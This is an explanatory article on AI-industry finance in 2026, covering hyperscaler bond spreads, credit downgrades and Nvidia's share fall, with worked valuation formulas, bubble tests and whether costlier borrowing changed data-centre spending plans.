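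Demand for hyperscaler bonds fell sharply over the year. Investors ordered five times as many as were on sale in February but less than twice as many by July, according to *The AI boom is increasingly built on debt* (Ma, 2026). Bank of America found that the five hyperscalers were paying about 0.6 percentage points more in interest than companies with the same rating and loan length, the largest premium of any investment-grade industry. In August, Neil Sutherland of Schroders said spreads on technology bonds had gone from well below the rest of the market to above it.

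Lenders raised borrowing costs mostly on long-term loans. Hyperscalers' short-term borrowing costs stayed stable, according to a fund manager, so investors were not worried about repayment in the near future. They were less sure what AI companies would be earning in ten or thirty years.

S&P lowered Oracle's rating to BBB−, one step above speculative grade, according to UBS. On October 30, S&P changed its outlook on Meta from stable to negative, which means a downgrade may follow. Yicai reported that S&P expects Meta's capex to stay high and its free cash flow to stay negative, and has doubts about how much Meta can earn from AI. Amazon's and Meta's debts were close to levels that could lead to a downgrade.

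CoreWeave, the neocloud, is in a far worse position. Thoelcke reported that its bonds due in 2032 traded at 80 cents on the dollar or less in October, yielding about 15%. If government bonds yield 5%, the same formula gives a 17% chance of default each year. But *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) found that about 96% of CoreWeave's debt carries interest of around 7%, because customers with strong credit ratings back it. An average of CoreWeave's borrowing costs would therefore hide how little lenders trust the company on its own.

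These readings don't suggest that lenders expect the established firms to default. S&P found that hyperscalers' spreads widened from September 2025 to July 2026 but were still low. Spreads on all investment-grade bonds were near their lowest since 2000, so lenders may be charging all borrowers too little. Ratings change more slowly than spreads because agencies usually wait for evidence that a company's finances have changed.

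### Why a fall in share prices does not prove a bubble

Share prices of AI companies fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. 虎嗅网 puts Nvidia's loss at 46% of its market value in seven weeks. Azhar reported that after the US midterm elections, the Nasdaq 100, a technology-heavy index of large companies, had its worst day since March 2020. Labia (2026) argued in *Economic view* that the sell-off exposed the boom's dependence on borrowed money.

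A price can fall because it was too high or because the world has changed. A simple formula separates the ingredients:

value = next year's cash flow ÷ (required return − growth rate)

If investors require 9% a year and expect growth of 5%, they should pay 25 times next year's cash flow. If the required return rises to 10%, they should pay only 20 times. The price falls by 20%, although nobody made a mistake and the company earns as much as before. Interest rates on ten-year US government bonds had reached their highest level since 2007. Azhar also expected the election result to make data centres more expensive.

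A fall of 46% is harder to explain this way. With unchanged cash flow, the gap between required return and growth would have to widen from 4 percentage points to 7.4. Investors must have become much more pessimistic about Nvidia's future. They may have been too optimistic before, or they may be too pessimistic now. Nvidia's profits over the next few years would settle the question.

Price-to-earnings ratios can also look reasonable in a bubble. In Fortune (2026), the strategist Dhaval Joshi describes AI as a "profit margin bubble" and expects chipmakers' margins to crash when supply catches up with demand. Nvidia earns about 56 cents per dollar of revenue. If its shares traded at 20 times earnings and the margin fell to 28 cents with sales unchanged, the same share price would be 40 times earnings. Anthropic's first-day value of $1.75 trillion was about 22 times its annualised revenue, so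 buyers were paying mostly for future growth.

GMO (2026), an investment firm, listed three usual signs that a major bubble has peaked: the most speculative shares collapse, high-quality shares do much better, and the overall market rises more slowly. None was evident in January. In November, Azhar called the sell-off "a flight to quality, not a collapse" and identified neoclouds as the weak link. He meant this as reassurance, but a flight to quality resembles GMO's second sign.

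Money can also move from one part of AI to another. 虎嗅网's study of 914 AI companies found that funding once fell by 86% in two years for business-automation AI and by 67% for computer vision, while total private investment in AI never halved for long. In November 2026, investors sold Nvidia shares and bought a record amount of Anthropic's.

### Statistical tests for a bubble

Wang and Chen combine five kinds of evidence: how exposed each company is to AI, its fundamental value, the pattern of its share price, the level of hype and new share sales, and whether capex pays for itself. They divide a share price into two parts:

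price = fundamental value + bubble

In the simplest case, investors who knowingly hold an overpriced share must expect the bubble part of its price to earn the same return as any other investment. Suppose a share worth $100 trades at $120 and investors require 10% a year. The extra $20 must then have an expected value of $22 next year. With a one-in-five chance that the bubble bursts and the extra value falls to zero, it has to grow to $27.50 if the bubble survives (22 ÷ 0.8). That is a rise of 37.5%, so a bubble that might burst has to grow much faster than the required return while it lasts.

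One family of bubble tests checks whether a price rises faster the higher it gets. Another fits a curve to prices in which growth speeds up and swings around the trend become more frequent as a crash approaches. A newer version adds measures of sentiment from news and social media.

These tests cannot tell a bubble from a business whose sales really are exploding. AI revenue grew more than fourfold in a year, so AI share prices could accelerate without any bubble. Wang and Chen therefore also test the gap between the price and an estimate of fundamental value:

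gap = log(price) − log(estimated value)

If a share costs $150, the log gap between its price and its estimated value is 0.41 when one analyst values it at $100 and 0.14 when another values it at $130. A test based on this gap may therefore indicate a bubble only because the analyst was pessimistic.

Each part of the industry then gets one of four labels: buildout, boom, bubble risk or fragile bubble. Wang and Chen designed these tests but did not run them. Based on existing evidence as of May 2026, they describe AI as a real technological revolution "with localized bubble dynamics". They saw the most risk in private labs, applications with thin profits and speculative data centres, and the least in large infrastructure companies with real earnings.

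Market prices in the autumn only partly fitted this ranking. Neocloud bonds did badly, as expected, but Nvidia, the most profitable infrastructure company, lost almost half its value, while Anthropic sold its shares above the planned price range. Prices over a few weeks can't show which investors were right, but Nvidia's fall shows that strong current profits offer little protection against a large drop.

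### Did dearer money change spending plans?

Whalen thinks the biggest spenders hardly care what they pay to borrow. He said of Mark Zuckerberg, "It's not the cost of capital. It's just getting the capital." Campe Goodman, a bond fund manager, also thought hyperscalers were ready to sell tens of billions of dollars of bonds whatever the market conditions.

That may be reckless, but it may also be reasonable. In the payback example, an extra 0.6 percentage points of interest on $700 billion costs $4.2 billion a year and raises the revenue needed by $7 billion, or 2%. The revenue needed differs by $155 billion depending on whether the chips last three years or five, so a firm unsure of their lifespan has little reason to cancel a data centre over the interest rate. CoreWeave has much more reason to, because paying 15% instead of 7% costs an extra $80 million a year on every $1 billion it borrows.

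The events of 2026 show how firms responded.

| When | What happened in the markets | What happened to spending |
|---|---|---|
| July | AI credit spreads widened and some borrowers postponed bond sales | Alphabet raised its 2026 capex plan to $195–205 billion and Amazon raised its plan to $220 billion |
| Late October | S&P gave Meta a negative outlook | Amazon said it would spend "meaningfully more" in 2027 |
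| October and November | AI shares fell heavily | Anthropic raised up to $81 billion for itself and its existing shareholders |

Bank of America thinks July previewed how the market will correct itself. When debt becomes too expensive, it expects companies to sell shares or convertible bonds instead, or to cut capex. So far, companies have changed when and how they raise money but have not cut total spending. After the July results, UBS put 2026 capex for the five hyperscalers and CoreWeave at $849 billion and raised its forecast of the hyperscalers' bond sales by about $45 billion. Alphabet's shares fell after its results, but the company did not scale back its plans to build.

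Lenders also kept funding companies with weaker cash flow. In late October, Broadcom arranged its $63 billion financing for Anthropic's chips, and SpaceX raised $40 billion from Apollo to buy chips, according to Rike and Buchanan (2026) in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*.

If established firms are spending their own money, their plans should survive a bad month in the bond market. The same is true if they are in a race they can't risk leaving, so the July test can't distinguish between these two explanations. It also doesn't rule out the view that the boom depends on outside capital, because investors charged more but never refused to supply the money.

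A harder test would be a longer period in which raising money is expensive through both bonds and shares. Alphabet had already sold shares when bond buyers became cautious in July, and Anthropic found plenty of buyers in November. The established firms also published their latest spending plans before the worst of the November sell-off, so their next results, in early 2027, will be more informative. According to Yicai, Mark Zandi, chief economist at Moody's, warned that AI could be the first part of the economy to get into trouble if interest rates stayed this high for more than a quarter or two.

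Even a cut in spending would be an ambiguous signal. Bank of America thinks electricity, permits and construction time may limit building more than money does. If capex falls short of the plans for 2027, the firms may have run out of willing lenders, or they may be waiting for a power connection.
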